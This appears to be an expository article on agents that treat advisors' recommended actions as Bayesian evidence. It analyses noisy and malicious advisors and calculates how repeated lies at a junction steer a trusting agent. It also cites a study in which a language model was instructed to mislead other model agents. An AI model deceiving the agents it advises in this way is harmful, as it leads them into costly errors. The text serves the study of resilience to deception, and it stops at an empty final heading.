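# Malicious Advisors and Collaborative Agents: Robustness to Noisy Advice and Resilience to Deliberate Deception

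## Agents, advisors and the assumption of good faith

A malicious advisor wants the party it advises to do badly. The problem arises wherever a person or machine acts on recommendations from someone who can see more, and many methods for using such recommendations assume that the advisor means well. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) presents one of these methods and explains it with an example from aviation.

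A pilot is flying at low altitude and knows of another aircraft to the left. An air traffic controller recommends a left turn, which looks wrong because it points the pilot at the traffic. But a pilot who trusts the controller will ask what the controller must have seen for a left turn to be right, and one answer would be high ground ahead. The pilot now thinks high ground is more likely than before, although the controller never mentioned it. The pilot still decides whether to turn. Under *ENR 1.1*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's general rules, American pilots flying under visual flight rules, who keep clear of other aircraft by looking out for them, may refuse a suggested heading.

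This reasoning assumes that the controller wants the aircraft to arrive safely. A controller who wanted a collision could make the same recommendation when the path ahead was clear, and careful reasoning would then lead the pilot to believe falsely that there was a hill ahead.

The pilot in this story is the agent, the party that decides and acts. The controller is the advisor, who sends recommendations but does not act. Depending on the field, papers also call the advisor a "suggester", "expert" or "sender". The cooperative assumption is that the advisor wants what the agent wants.

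### Beliefs, policies and values

The standard model of an agent in the pilot's position is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, a description of everything that matters to the task, such as where the aircraft and hills are. The agent cannot see the state. It receives an observation that depends on the state but may mislead, such as a glimpse through cloud. It then chooses an action and collects a reward, a number that measures how well the step went, and the state changes, partly by chance. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones.

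Because the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, describe the belief as a sufficient statistic of the agent's history: once the agent has computed it properly, it can throw away the record of past actions and observations and lose nothing relevant to the next decision. The agent revises the belief by Bayes' rule. If it held belief $b$, took action $a$ and then received observation $o$, its new probability for state $s'$ is

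$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum on the right gives the predicted probability of each state after the world has changed since the last step. Multiplying it by the probability of receiving this observation in that state raises the probability of states where the observation was to be expected and lowers that of the others. The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

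A small case shows the arithmetic. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, put an agent in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the right door when the tiger is on the left earns 10, and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent may also listen, at a cost of 1, and what it hears gives the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. It starts at 50-50. If it hears the tiger on the left, Bayes' rule gives

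$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

for the left side. A second noise from the left raises this to about 0.97. A second noise from the right instead would cancel the first and return the agent to 50-50.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. With one decision left in the tiger problem, the value of opening the right door is 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is not, and the agent can average these values, weighted by its belief. If the agent believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.5, the average is −45, far worse than the −1 for listening. At 0.85 it is still −6.5, but at 0.97 it is about 6.7, and the agent should open the door. When the agent can go on playing, Kaelbling and colleagues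 found that an optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

When they reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required margin rose from two to five. So the agent's caution depends on the source reliability specified in its model, and nothing in the two-door problem lets it discover that this figure is wrong.

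Kaelbling and colleagues note that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, and they count asking for directions as a way of sensing. Asmar and Kochenderfer treat unrequested advice similarly. Their agent takes a recommended action as another observation, which it assumes is more likely in states where the action would be a good one. The pilot treated the left turn the same way.

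### Why an agent listens

An agent takes advice because the advisor may see or know something the agent does not. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, give two examples: a human operator who tells a search-and-rescue robot where to look, and a passenger who warns a self-driving car of a hazard its sensors have missed. Neither advisor needs to be better than the machine at the whole task, since a passenger who could not plan the route can still see a child behind a parked van.

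The gains from advice can be large. One test problem in the 2022 work was Tag, a game in which the agent chases an opponent around a grid and cannot see it unless both are in the same cell. The agent loses 1 point per move, gains 10 for a successful tag and loses 10 for a mistaken one. It averaged −10.7 alone and about −1.8 with an advisor that always knew where the opponent was, compared with −1.7 for an agent that could see everything itself. The advisor made only about three recommendations per game that differed from what the agent was already going to do. In the harder of two versions of RockSample, where a robot must work out which rocks are worth collecting, advice raised the average from 10.1 to 16.4, compared with 16.7 for an agent that could see everything. These figures come from the most favourable case, an all-knowing advisor on the agent's side, so they are best read as an upper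 limit on what advice can add in these games.

Language-model agents take advice in ordinary prose, and it can help or mislead them. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, picking the best offer among listings that included a scam, and choosing a code change that repairs a security hole. A second model sent advice. When it was instructed to help, the agents' success rate rose by 20 percentage points on average, to 91%. When it was instructed to mislead, the rate fell to 41 points below the unadvised level. The paper calls the missing skill vigilance, the ability to use helpful advice and reject harmful advice.

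An agent could protect itself completely from bad advice by ignoring all advisors, but in Tag that would mean going back to −10.7. It is harder to keep most of the gain from advice while avoiding the loss, and how much harder depends on the type of advisor.

### Noisy, self-interested and malicious advisors

A noisy advisor shares the agent's goal but makes mistakes. Asmar and Kochenderfer list operator fatigue, failing sensors and changing conditions as causes. These errors count as noise because they do not depend on what would hurt the agent. A tired operator, for example, is as likely to slip when the stakes are low as when they are high. In their 2025 method, the agent no longer has to know in advance how good the advisor is, because it revises its estimate as recommendations come in. However, it still assumes that the advisor shares its goal. An advisor at the bottom of the method's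 scale gives random advice, which is useless but not hostile.

A self-interested advisor has goals that partly overlap with the agent's. Economists have studied this case most closely, under the name "cheap talk", meaning messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes, Wolitzky (2024) uses an example to show why such an advisor misreports. Only the advisor knows whether a quantity is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The agent wants to choose an action equal to the quantity, while the advisor wants the action to be 3/16 higher. If the agent believed every report, an advisor who saw 0 would report 1/4, because the resulting action would miss the advisor's ideal by only 1/16 instead of 3/16. Fully honest reporting therefore cannot last. A vaguer report, "lower half" or "upper half", can still be credible and informative if the four values have suitable probabilities.

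Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, had proved the general version. Under their assumptions, the better-informed party in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies, and its reports are more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. Even an advisor with no concern for the agent can be worth hearing. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale and does not care which good the buyer chooses. The seller can truthfully say which is better for the buyer, and both are better off than if the seller had said nothing.

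A malicious advisor chooses its advice to make the agent do badly. Wolitzky notes that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, each side does exactly as well in every equilibrium as it would under babbling, where the advisor's messages are unrelated to the truth. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own, and the agent's beliefs are correct given the advisor's strategy. An agent that knows its advisor is malicious can ignore the advice and lose only the help a well-meaning advisor might have given.

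That reassurance does not hold for an agent that assumes its advisor is cooperative. The economic results suppose that the agent knows what the advisor wants, whereas a cooperative agent assumes good faith before the first message arrives. Suppose that the agent in the tiger problem relies on a person who can see behind the doors instead of on its own hearing, and believes that this person is right 85% of the time. The agent waits until the reports placing the tiger behind one door outnumber the others by two, which makes it 97% confident, and then opens the other door. If the person is an honest observer with the assumed accuracy, the agent opens the tiger's door about 3 times in 100. If the person always names the wrong side, the agent makes the same calculations and is just as confident after two reports, but it opens the tiger's door every time.

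Here, an agent is robust if it keeps performing well when advice contains unplanned errors, and resilient if it keeps performing well when someone chooses the advice to mislead it. The distinction comes from the end of the 2022 paper, where Asmar and Kochenderfer describe their method as designed to tolerate suboptimal suggestions but "not resilient to bad actors". They write that a "maleficent" advisor would skew the agent's belief towards situations that would explain the suggestions. Other fields define these terms differently. *Beyond Robustness*, a 2021 survey of robot teams by Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, calls a system robust if it withstands bounded disturbances without changing its structure, and resilient if it can adapt to disturbances that nobody modelled, whether or not anyone intended them.

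### What a malicious advisor may have

"Malicious" describes a motive. How much damage the motive can do depends on what the advisor knows and how often it gets to speak, and researchers have granted it quite different powers:

- It may know the true state. Bayraktar (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, studies a forecaster who combines the predictions of two experts, one of whom knows the true outcome of every round beforehand and predicts so as to maximise the forecaster's loss. Robinson and colleagues likewise gave their advisor the correct solution to each task. An advisor with this knowledge never helps by accident.
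- It may know the agent's policy, or the rule by which the agent learns. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System (2020)* fixes the learning rule and looks for the malicious expert's best plan against it. That expert also knows how accurate the honest expert is. The learner, for its part, does not strategise at all.
- It may have watched how the agent reacted to earlier advice. In the website task of Robinson and colleagues the advisor saw the agent's recent decisions and could fit its next message to them.
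- Timing may be in its hands. Unless the agent has a way to ask, as Asmar and Kochenderfer observed in 2025, the advisor decides when a recommendation arrives. They were thinking of the burden on a helpful advisor, who has to keep judging whether a suggestion would be useful now. A hostile one can use the same freedom to wait for the moment when the agent is least sure of itself.
- Contact may be repeated. An advisor that speaks once can exploit only the trust the agent started with, whereas one that speaks every round can spend some rounds earning more.

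An advisor may have only some of these powers. The advisor in the website task had three. It knew the best next step, saw the agent's recent decisions, and spoke at every move. It could not choose when to speak because its schedule was fixed, and Robinson and colleagues do not list the agent's policy among the things they gave it. A stranger who posts a bad tip on a message board may have none of these powers except knowing that the tip is bad. A defence that works against the stranger may fail against an advisor that knows the defence, so a claim of resilience means little unless it specifies which powers the advisor had.

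In both the 2022 framework and the language-model experiments, the advisor cannot act on the world directly, so it can cause harm only through the agent's decisions. In the 2022 framework, it also cannot argue for its advice, because it can send at most one recommended action per step, chosen from the actions already available to the agent.

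## How an agent turns a recommended action into evidence

The advisor in the 2022 framework sends only a recommended action, so the agent has to infer the state of the world from it.

Asmar and Kochenderfer considered other ways to use such a message. An agent could follow every recommendation, or only those that meet some fixed condition. Either way, it would learn nothing about the world from the advice, and would go back to acting on its old belief once the advisor stopped giving advice. A designer could instead include the advisor in the POMDP, but that requires detailed knowledge of the advisor beforehand, and the agent would have to maintain beliefs about both the advisor and the world.

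In their own method, the agent treats the recommended action as one more observation, revises its belief, and uses its usual policy to choose an action for the revised belief, without ever deciding whether to obey. The revised belief sometimes leads the agent to take the recommended action, but the change in belief can also be too small to alter its plan.

### The belief update

Write $\sigma$ for the recommended action. If the agent held belief $b$, took action $a$, and then received both an ordinary observation $o$ and the recommendation $\sigma$, its new probability for state $s'$ is

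$$b'(s') \propto P(\sigma \mid s')\; P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The first factor is the probability that the advisor would recommend $\sigma$ if the world were in state $s'$. Everything after it is the ordinary Bayesian update. The $\propto$ means that the rescaling denominator is omitted.

The equation is this short because Asmar and Kochenderfer assume that, given the current state, a recommendation is independent of everything else that has happened so far, including the agent's past actions and the advisor's own earlier recommendations. They concede that this is not always true, but consider it often reasonable. The assumption lets the agent process the observation and the recommendation in either order and handle a missing recommendation without difficulty. Each further advisor adds only one more factor to the product.

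The assumption can also make the agent overcount evidence. Suppose an advisor has misread the map and therefore advises the agent three times to go west. The agent multiplies in the factor three times, as if three separate observations had agreed, whereas a person would count the advice as one opinion stated three times.

### Two models of the advisor

The agent has no record of how the advisor behaves, so it estimates $P(\sigma \mid s)$ from its own policy. For each state, it works out what it would do if it knew the world was in that state, and assumes the advisor would probably recommend the same thing. The pilot who wonders when a left turn would make sense is reasoning this way. This step assumes the advisor is cooperative, because the agent's policy can only predict the advice of someone who wants what the agent wants.

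Asmar and Kochenderfer give two versions of this stand-in. The "scaled rational" model is

$$P(\sigma \mid s) = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } \sigma = \pi(s) \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\tau}{|A|-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the action that the agent's policy would choose if it were certain of state $s$, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, expresses trust. At $\tau = 1$ a single recommendation rules out every state in which the policy would have chosen something else.

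Lower values leave some room for error. Tag has five actions, so $\tau = 0.99$ makes a recommendation 0.99/0.0025 = 396 times as likely in a state where it is right as in a state where it is wrong. At $\tau = 0.5$ the ratio is still 4, because the model spreads the remaining probability over the other four actions. The agent would disregard the advice altogether only if $\tau$ fell to 0.2.

The "noisy rational" model uses the action values, and so takes account of how bad a mistake would be:

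$$P(\sigma \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, Q(s,\sigma))}{\sum_{a \in A} \exp(\lambda\, Q(s,a))}$$

Here $\lambda \ge 0$ is the rationality coefficient. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) illustrate it with a state in which three actions have values 5, 4 and 3. At $\lambda = 0$, the advisor recommends each action with probability 1/3. At $\lambda = 1$, the three exponentials are about 148, 55 and 20, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $\lambda = 5$, the advisor recommends the best action with probability above 0.99.

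A recommendation is evidence about the state when these probabilities differ between states. For example, an agent at a junction is chasing an opponent who is either to the north or to the west. Moving towards the opponent is worth 5, waiting 4, and moving away 3. The agent thinks north is 70% likely, but the advisor recommends west. With $\lambda = 1$, the advisor would recommend west with probability 0.67 if the opponent were to the west and 0.09 if the opponent were to the north, so the recommendation favours west by a factor of about 7.4. The agent now puts 76% on west and goes west. If it had started out 95% sure of north, the same recommendation would have left it 72% sure of north, and it would still have gone north. If the advisor had recommended waiting, the agent's beliefs would not have changed, because that advice is equally likely in both states.

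The factor of 7.4 is $e^{2\lambda}$ at $\lambda = 1$, where 2 is the gap between the values of the right and wrong moves. The strength of the evidence depends on $\lambda$ multiplied by a difference in value, so doubling every reward in a task has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. Therefore, $\lambda = 1$ does not represent the same level of trust in every task.

The two models also treat advisors' mistakes differently. The scaled model fits the tired operator, whose slips do not depend on the stakes. In the noisy model, slips that lose many points are rare. At $\lambda = 1$, a recommendation worth 10 points less than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely.

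*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on inferring people's goals from their behaviour, gives a formal argument for the exponential form. Suppose we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available. Many probability distributions over choices would fit, but the exponential one has the maximum entropy, which means it adds no further assumption about the person. A wider margin corresponds to a lower coefficient.

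But people's behaviour often has further regularities. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which discusses the same kind of model under another name, argues that it fails to capture systematically suboptimal behaviour. A person who never remembers the back staircase makes the same mistake every time, whereas the model treats each mistake as a new random draw. This is the repeated-recommendation problem, and it arises even with well-meaning advisors.

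### Tests in Tag and RockSample

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method in simulation on two standard problems. In Tag, the agent starts without knowing where the opponent is, and the opponent moves away from it 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. A game ends when the agent tags the opponent or after 100 steps. The usual code for Tag lets the opponent waste moves by running into walls. Their version does not, which makes the opponent harder to catch, so their scores are not comparable with those in other papers.

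*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) introduced RockSample, a model of a rover on a scientific survey. The rover knows its own position and every rock's, but not which rocks are good. Sampling a good rock or leaving the map gives a reward of 10, and sampling a bad rock gives −10. The rover can check any rock with a long-range sensor, but the readings become less reliable with distance. With four rocks, the rover has nine actions: four moves, one for sampling, and one check per rock.

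The 2022 tests used two versions of RockSample. RockSample(7,8,20,0) has a 7-by-7 grid, eight rocks and no penalty for using the sensor. RockSample(8,4,10,−1) has an 8-by-8 grid and four rocks. Its sensor loses accuracy faster with distance, and each reading carries a 1-point penalty. Its rocks lie near the corners, so a move in the wrong direction substantially reduces the agent's reward.

All the agents used the same precomputed policy. The unaided agent received no advice. The perfect-knowledge agent could see the true state, so its average reward is a ceiling for that policy. The naive agent followed each recommendation with a fixed probability but never updated its belief in response. The remaining agents updated their beliefs using one of the two advisor models. In the first round of tests, the advisor knew the true state and recommended whatever the shared policy would do there. The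 table gives average rewards, each followed by the number of recommendations per game that differed from what the agent was about to do.

| Agent | Tag | RockSample(7,8,20,0) | RockSample(8,4,10,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | −10.7 | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Perfect knowledge | −1.7 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| Naive, always follows | −1.6 (3.7) | 28.5 (15.3) | 16.9 (8.4) |
| Naive, follows half the time | −6.8 (15.2) | 23.8 (15.1) | 12.7 (7.8) |
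| Scaled, τ = 0.99 | −1.8 (3.1) | 27.4 (6.4) | 16.4 (2.8) |
| Scaled, τ = 0.50 | −3.6 (3.9) | 27.0 (7.8) | 16.3 (3.2) |
| Noisy, λ = 5 | −1.8 (3.2) | 27.5 (7.8) | 16.4 (4.6) |
| Noisy, λ = 1 | −2.4 (3.6) | 26.8 (10.6) | 16.2 (5.2) |

The fully obedient agent did best, as expected, because its advisor ran the agent's own policy with perfect information, so obeying amounted to having that information. It beat the perfect-knowledge agent by small margins, about the size of the sampling error. Agents that updated their beliefs earned slightly less reward, with a loss of at most about 1 point at the highest trust settings.

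In the four-rock problem, the scaled agent with $\tau = 0.99$ needed 2.8 differing recommendations, while the naive agent needed 8.4. When the advisor sends the rover towards a distant rock, an agent that updates its belief concludes that the rock is probably good and keeps heading there. The naive agent takes one step, but its belief hasn't changed, so it needs the same advice again. The difference was much smaller in Tag, at 3.1 against 3.7. This is probably because the opponent keeps moving, so what the agent infers from a recommendation soon goes out of date, whereas a good rock stays good until the rover samples it.

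Updating also made the agents less sensitive to their trust settings. A naive agent that obeyed half the time lost more than half of the benefit of advice in Tag and about 60% of it in the four-rock problem, where the scaled agent with $\tau = 0.5$ kept nearly all of it. These two settings are not really equivalent, since with nine actions $\tau = 0.5$ still makes each recommendation count eight to one. The fairer comparison is that the updating agent learns from every recommendation, including those a naive agent would discard by not following them.

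In these runs the agents skipped the update whenever the advice matched their own plan. Asmar and Kochenderfer found skipping it made little difference in Tag and RockSample, but expect agreement could be important evidence elsewhere. In Tag, they also varied the share of recommendations that reached the agent. The updating agents earned more than the naive agent from an intermittent advisor and needed fewer recommendations per step.

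### Advisors who do not know the state

The update equation treats advice as a response to the true state, but real advisors respond to what they believe. Asmar and Kochenderfer examined this in an appendix, using the four-rock problem and an advisor that had a belief about the rocks but didn't know their true state. They set that belief by choosing the probabilities the advisor initially gave to a good rock being good and to a bad rock being good.

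An advisor that initially gave every rock a 50% chance of being good knew no more than the agent. It never disagreed with the agent's plan, and the reward stayed at about 10.1. An advisor that started at 75% for good rocks and 25% for bad ones raised the naive agent's reward to 13.7 and that of the scaled agent with $\tau = 0.99$ to 14.6. With this advisor, updating on the advice worked better than obeying it, presumably because the agent could combine partly informed advice with its own sensor readings. The noisy agents earned 13.4 to 13.7, about the same as the naive one.

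So the method does not need an all-knowing advisor. However, in every setting the first number was at least 50% and the second was at most 50%, so the advisors were hesitant to different degrees but none started out leaning the wrong way about any rock. The appendix therefore does not test an advisor that is sincere, confident and mistaken.

In a later paper, *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2026) note that conditioning advice on the true state becomes less reliable when advisors base their suggestions on beliefs about that state. In the newer method, each agent in a team keeps a list of the beliefs a teammate might hold, given what that teammate could have observed. When the teammate suggests an action, the agent deletes every belief under which the teammate's policy would have chosen a different action. It then combines the remaining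 beliefs with its own.

In a two-agent version of the tiger problem, this method earned 58.5, compared with 59.5 for a team that shared all its observations and −68.1 for agents that ignored each other's messages. However, it rules out beliefs completely, as the scaled model does with $\tau = 1$. It assumes that teammates always suggest what they believe is best, so one suggestion sent in error can remove the teammate's actual belief from the list. The 2022 update models advisors' knowledge more crudely but allows for mistakes.

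### Why random errors do little damage

To test that allowance, Asmar and Kochenderfer replaced some of the all-knowing advisor's recommendations with random ones, in Tag and in the four-rock problem. They drew each random recommendation uniformly from all the actions, and raised the chance of a replacement from 0 to 1. The obedient agent got steadily worse as that chance increased. The updating agents performed well even at high trust settings, and could still beat the unaided agent when more than half of the recommendations were random.

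One reason is that the agent multiplies its existing belief by a factor based on each recommendation. In the junction example, a mistaken "west" could not make an agent that was 95% sure of north go west. If the agent has given a state zero probability, no recommendation can raise it, because zero times any factor is zero.

This makes some of the worst random advice harmless. Suppose the advisor in Tag randomly recommends a tag when the opponent is elsewhere. A naive agent obeys and loses 10 points. The updating agent sees that the opponent is not in its cell, so it has already ruled out the only states in which tagging would be right. The scaled model gives the recommendation the same low probability in all the remaining states, so the agent's belief is unchanged after rescaling. Something similar should happen in the four-rock problem when the random draw is a sensor check, as it is four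 times out of nine. An advisor who knows the rocks has no use for the sensor, so a recommendation to check a rock is equally unlikely in every state and the belief does not change.

Random errors are also spread evenly over the wrong actions. If half the recommendations in Tag are random, the advisor still names the right action 60% of the time, because one random draw in five is right. It names each of the four wrong actions 10% of the time. If 80% of the recommendations are random, it still names the right action 36% of the time and each wrong one 16%.

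This matters most for an agent with $\tau = 0.99$. Its factor of 396 is far too large for such an advisor (at half random, the correct factor is 6), so a single error can overturn a confident belief. But the next correct recommendation shifts the belief back just as strongly. As with the noises in the tiger problem, the belief depends on how far the recommendations pointing to one state outnumber those pointing to another, and over several steps the true state gains the lead. The agent's own observations also help. This recovery depends on the wrong recommendations being scattered, and an advisor who chose them deliberately could avoid scattering them.

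The protection has limits even against random errors. The 2022 noise test left out the eight-rock problem, which Asmar and Kochenderfer ran in 2025 with an advisor whose true coefficient was $\lambda = 1$. The advisor's errors followed the noisy rational model, so they were mostly actions only a little worse than the best. The unaided agent scored 21.6. An agent that correctly assumed $\lambda = 1$ scored 23.6, but one that trusted the advisor too much, assuming $\lambda = 5$, scored 15.0. In the four-rock problem, the overtrusting agent scored about the same as the unaided agent (10.0 against 10.2), and in Tag it scored a point higher.

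The eight-rock rover has a free and fairly accurate sensor, so it may have had more good information of its own for bad advice to displace. At the junction, a recommendation from an advisor with $\lambda = 1$ should change the odds by a factor of 7.4. An agent that wrongly assumes $\lambda = 5$ changes them by a factor of 22,000, and one mistaken "west" takes the agent from 95% sure of north to 99.9% sure of west.

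## How a deceptive advisor steers the agent, and why tests with random errors miss it

Random mistakes partly cancel, but a malicious advisor can make every recommendation point the same way.

### Two lies at the junction

In this example, the agent is back at the junction, and the opponent it is chasing is either to the north or to the west. The agent has the five actions of Tag (four moves and a tag), uses the scaled rational model, and trusts its advisor at $\tau = 0.75$. The opponent is to the north and stays there. The agent is 90% sure of this. The advisor knows it for certain but recommends going west.

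The agent works out how likely this recommendation would be in each state. If the opponent were to the west, west would be the right move, and the model gives the recommendation a probability of 0.75. If the opponent were to the north, west would be one of four wrong actions that share the remaining 0.25, so its probability would be 0.0625. Hearing "west" therefore multiplies the odds on west by

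$$\frac{0.75}{0.0625} = 12$$

The agent started with odds of 9 to 1 on north. One lie changes the odds to 9 to 12, a 43% probability of north, and the agent now plans to go west. If the advisor repeats the lie before the agent has seen anything new, the odds become 9 to 144, or 6%.

The agent's own senses can slow this down. Suppose that before each recommendation it gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. A correct reading multiplies the odds on north by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the lie then divides them by 12. Even if every reading is correct, the odds shrink to a third at every step. But one reading in five is wrong and divides the odds by 4. On average (geometric mean), a reading multiplies the odds by about 2.3, so the agent needs about three readings to undo one lie.

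The table gives the probability that the agent assigns to the truth.

| Lies so far | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.99 | τ = 0.75, with a correct reading before each lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 43% | 2% | 75% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.006% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5% | under 0.001% | 25% |

More trust makes the agent easier to steer. At $\tau = 0.99$, each lie favors the wrong state by 396 to one, and the agent needs about seven readings to undo it. At $\tau = 1$, one lie permanently rules out the true state. The 2022 paper's experiments used values from 0.5 to 0.99. However, the published code, whose instructions appear in Ecosyste.ms' *Repository for Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022), defaults to 1.

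To withstand a lie at every step, the agent would have to set $\tau$ below about 0.36. Honest advice would then change the odds by a factor of at most about 2.3, which is less than one correct sensor reading changes them.

### When the agent skips advice it agrees with

In the published tests, the agents updated their beliefs only when the advice differed from what they already planned to do. In the example, the agent already plans to go west after the first lie, so under this rule a second "west" has no effect. Its belief in north stays at 43% instead of falling to 6%, but it still goes the wrong way.

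With the sensor added, the skip rule limits how confident the agent becomes in west, but it doesn't stop the agent from acting on the lies. Whenever correct readings bring the agent back to favouring north, the advisor's "west" contradicts its plan again, so the agent gives it full weight. From the third step on, the agent favours west every time it has heard the advisor, even if all its readings are correct. But its belief in north never falls below about 8%, so once the lies stop, it needs only two correct readings to favour north again. Without the skip rule, it would need seven more correct readings after ten lies and ten correct readings.

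The rule also discards honest confirmation. Suppose the advisor truthfully says "north" three times, and then an attacker takes over the channel. An agent that counted those three recommendations would have odds of more than 15,000 to 1 on north, and the attacker would need four lies to overturn that belief. An agent that skipped them would still be at 9 to 1, and one lie would be enough.

### Why the agent does not catch on

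The factor of 12 comes from the agent's policy and its setting of $\tau$. The advisor cannot change it, so the hundredth lie counts as much as the first. An advisor who knows the task and $\tau$ can therefore calculate in advance how many lies it will need. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the cooperative assumption gives it the wrong probabilities. If $P(\sigma \mid s)$ described the real advisor, an agent facing a habitual liar would treat "west" as evidence for north.

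Repetition makes this worse because the agent counts each lie as fresh evidence. If it counted the repeated "west" as one opinion, its belief would stop at 43%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a 2022 result by Levy and co-authors about a listener who handles any single message perfectly but treats several related messages as independent. A sender who can send many messages and choose how they are related can give this listener almost any belief in any state of the world, and so obtain the outcome the sender likes best. A rational listener who knew how the sender produced the messages would be much harder to persuade, because its beliefs would have to average out to its initial belief.

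Language-model agents do not run this calculation, but they may have a similar weakness. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) studied such agents in a simulated New York City. Based on a rough after-the-fact classification of 1,500 episodes, it attributes the agents' failures less to isolated bad suggestions than to plausible influence that builds up over time.

The agent also has no way to represent the possibility that the advisor is lying. Its belief covers only the opponent's possible positions, so it has to attribute every conflict between the advice and its own senses to the world or to bad luck. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that receives a message placing a target at coordinates it has already searched, and so can tell that the message is false. An agent using the 2022 method would also ignore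 such a message, having already ruled out that location, but it would learn nothing about the sender and would give full weight to the next plausible lie.

An agent can keep consulting a useless advisor. In the 2025 experiments, Asmar and Kochenderfer let agents in Tag ask for advice without limit. An agent that assumed $\lambda = 5$ asked 3.5 times per game when the advisor was that good. When the advisor's recommendations were random, it asked 21.6 times and took 85 steps to finish, compared with 35 for an agent that never asked. Presumably the random advice kept it uncertain, and it kept asking because it assumed the answers were good. A consistent liar would produce fewer signs of trouble, since its answers would agree with one another.

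So far the advisor has lied at every step, but it doesn't have to. Suppose an agent follows advice on ten decisions, where a mistake loses 1 point on nine of them and 50 on the tenth. With a noisy advisor that is wrong one time in ten, regardless of the stakes, the agent loses 5.9 points on average. A malicious advisor that also gives one wrong recommendation in ten will give it on the 50-point decision, so the agent loses 50 points. Both advisors are 90% accurate, so we could not tell them apart from a record of their accuracy.

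Choosing the target well does not always help an attacker. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied an attacker who has full knowledge of the system and alters messages between learning agents. They proposed ways to pick the most vulnerable messages, agents and moments, and better ways to craft the alterations. These methods made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios they tested.

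### What tests with random errors measure

The difference between noise and lying is easy to see in the logarithm of the odds, because evidence that multiplies the odds adds to their logarithm. At $\tau = 0.75$, a recommendation of "north" adds $\ln 12$, or about 2.5, to the log-odds on north, and "west" subtracts the same amount. The other three actions are equally unlikely in both states, so recommending them changes nothing. An advisor who picks uniformly among the five actions says "north" and "west" equally often, so its average effect is zero, while a liar subtracts 2.5 every time.

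The gap widens with time. If each recommendation moves the log-odds by one step, then after ten recommendations the liar will have moved them ten steps in the same direction, while random advice will typically have moved them about two steps in either direction.

Let $r$, from 0 to 1, be the share of random recommendations in the 2022 noise test by Asmar and Kochenderfer. If the agent counts every recommendation, the average push towards the truth at the junction is

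$$(1 - r)\,\ln 12$$

This falls from 2.5 to zero as $r$ rises and never becomes negative, whereas the liar's push is −2.5. The experiment therefore tests advisors ranging from helpful on average to useless, but not malicious ones.

The skip rule complicates this slightly. While the agent is right, it skips a random "north" and counts a random "west", so random advice lowers the log-odds by about 0.5 per recommendation. While the agent is wrong, the same rule makes random advice move it back towards the right answer. Random advice therefore makes the agent uncertain, whereas the lies lead it to favour the wrong answer. An 80% accurate sensor can overcome the uncertainty caused by random advice, since each reading adds about 0.8 to the log-odds on average.

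Running more random games would not help much. With five actions, a random advisor would say "west" ten times in a row in only about one in ten million sequences. Thousands of games would almost certainly include no such sequence, and a single one would barely affect the average.

Apparently no one has published a test of this method against a malicious advisor. The 2025 experiments used advisors with coefficients from 0, which gives random advice, to 10. They also included one advisor that did not follow the noisy rational model, a simulated sensor in Tag that pointed the agent towards a wall when the opponent was near it. That advisor was truthful, and the agents did better with it than without. Robinson and colleagues instructed an advisor to mislead, but their agents were language models, which do not use this belief update.

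The 2022 code has no option for a malicious advisor either. According to the instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the user can set how random the advisor is, how much it knows, how often its messages arrive and how many it may send. One of these settings comes close to such an option. In RockSample, the user can set the probability of being good that the advisor initially assigns to good rocks and to bad rocks. Setting this to 0 for good rocks and 1 for bad rocks should produce an advisor that believes every good rock is bad and every bad rock is good. It would be sincere and would not choose when to mislead the agent, but its advice would be consistently wrong, unlike a random advisor's.

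The arithmetic above follows from the method's equations, so lies can almost certainly shift the agent's belief. How many points the agent would lose as a result in Tag or RockSample is unknown. In Tag, an agent that reaches a cell can see whether the opponent is there, so the advisor would have to keep making up new locations. In RockSample, a single successful lie could make the rover sample a bad rock and lose 10 points.

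### Average loss and worst loss

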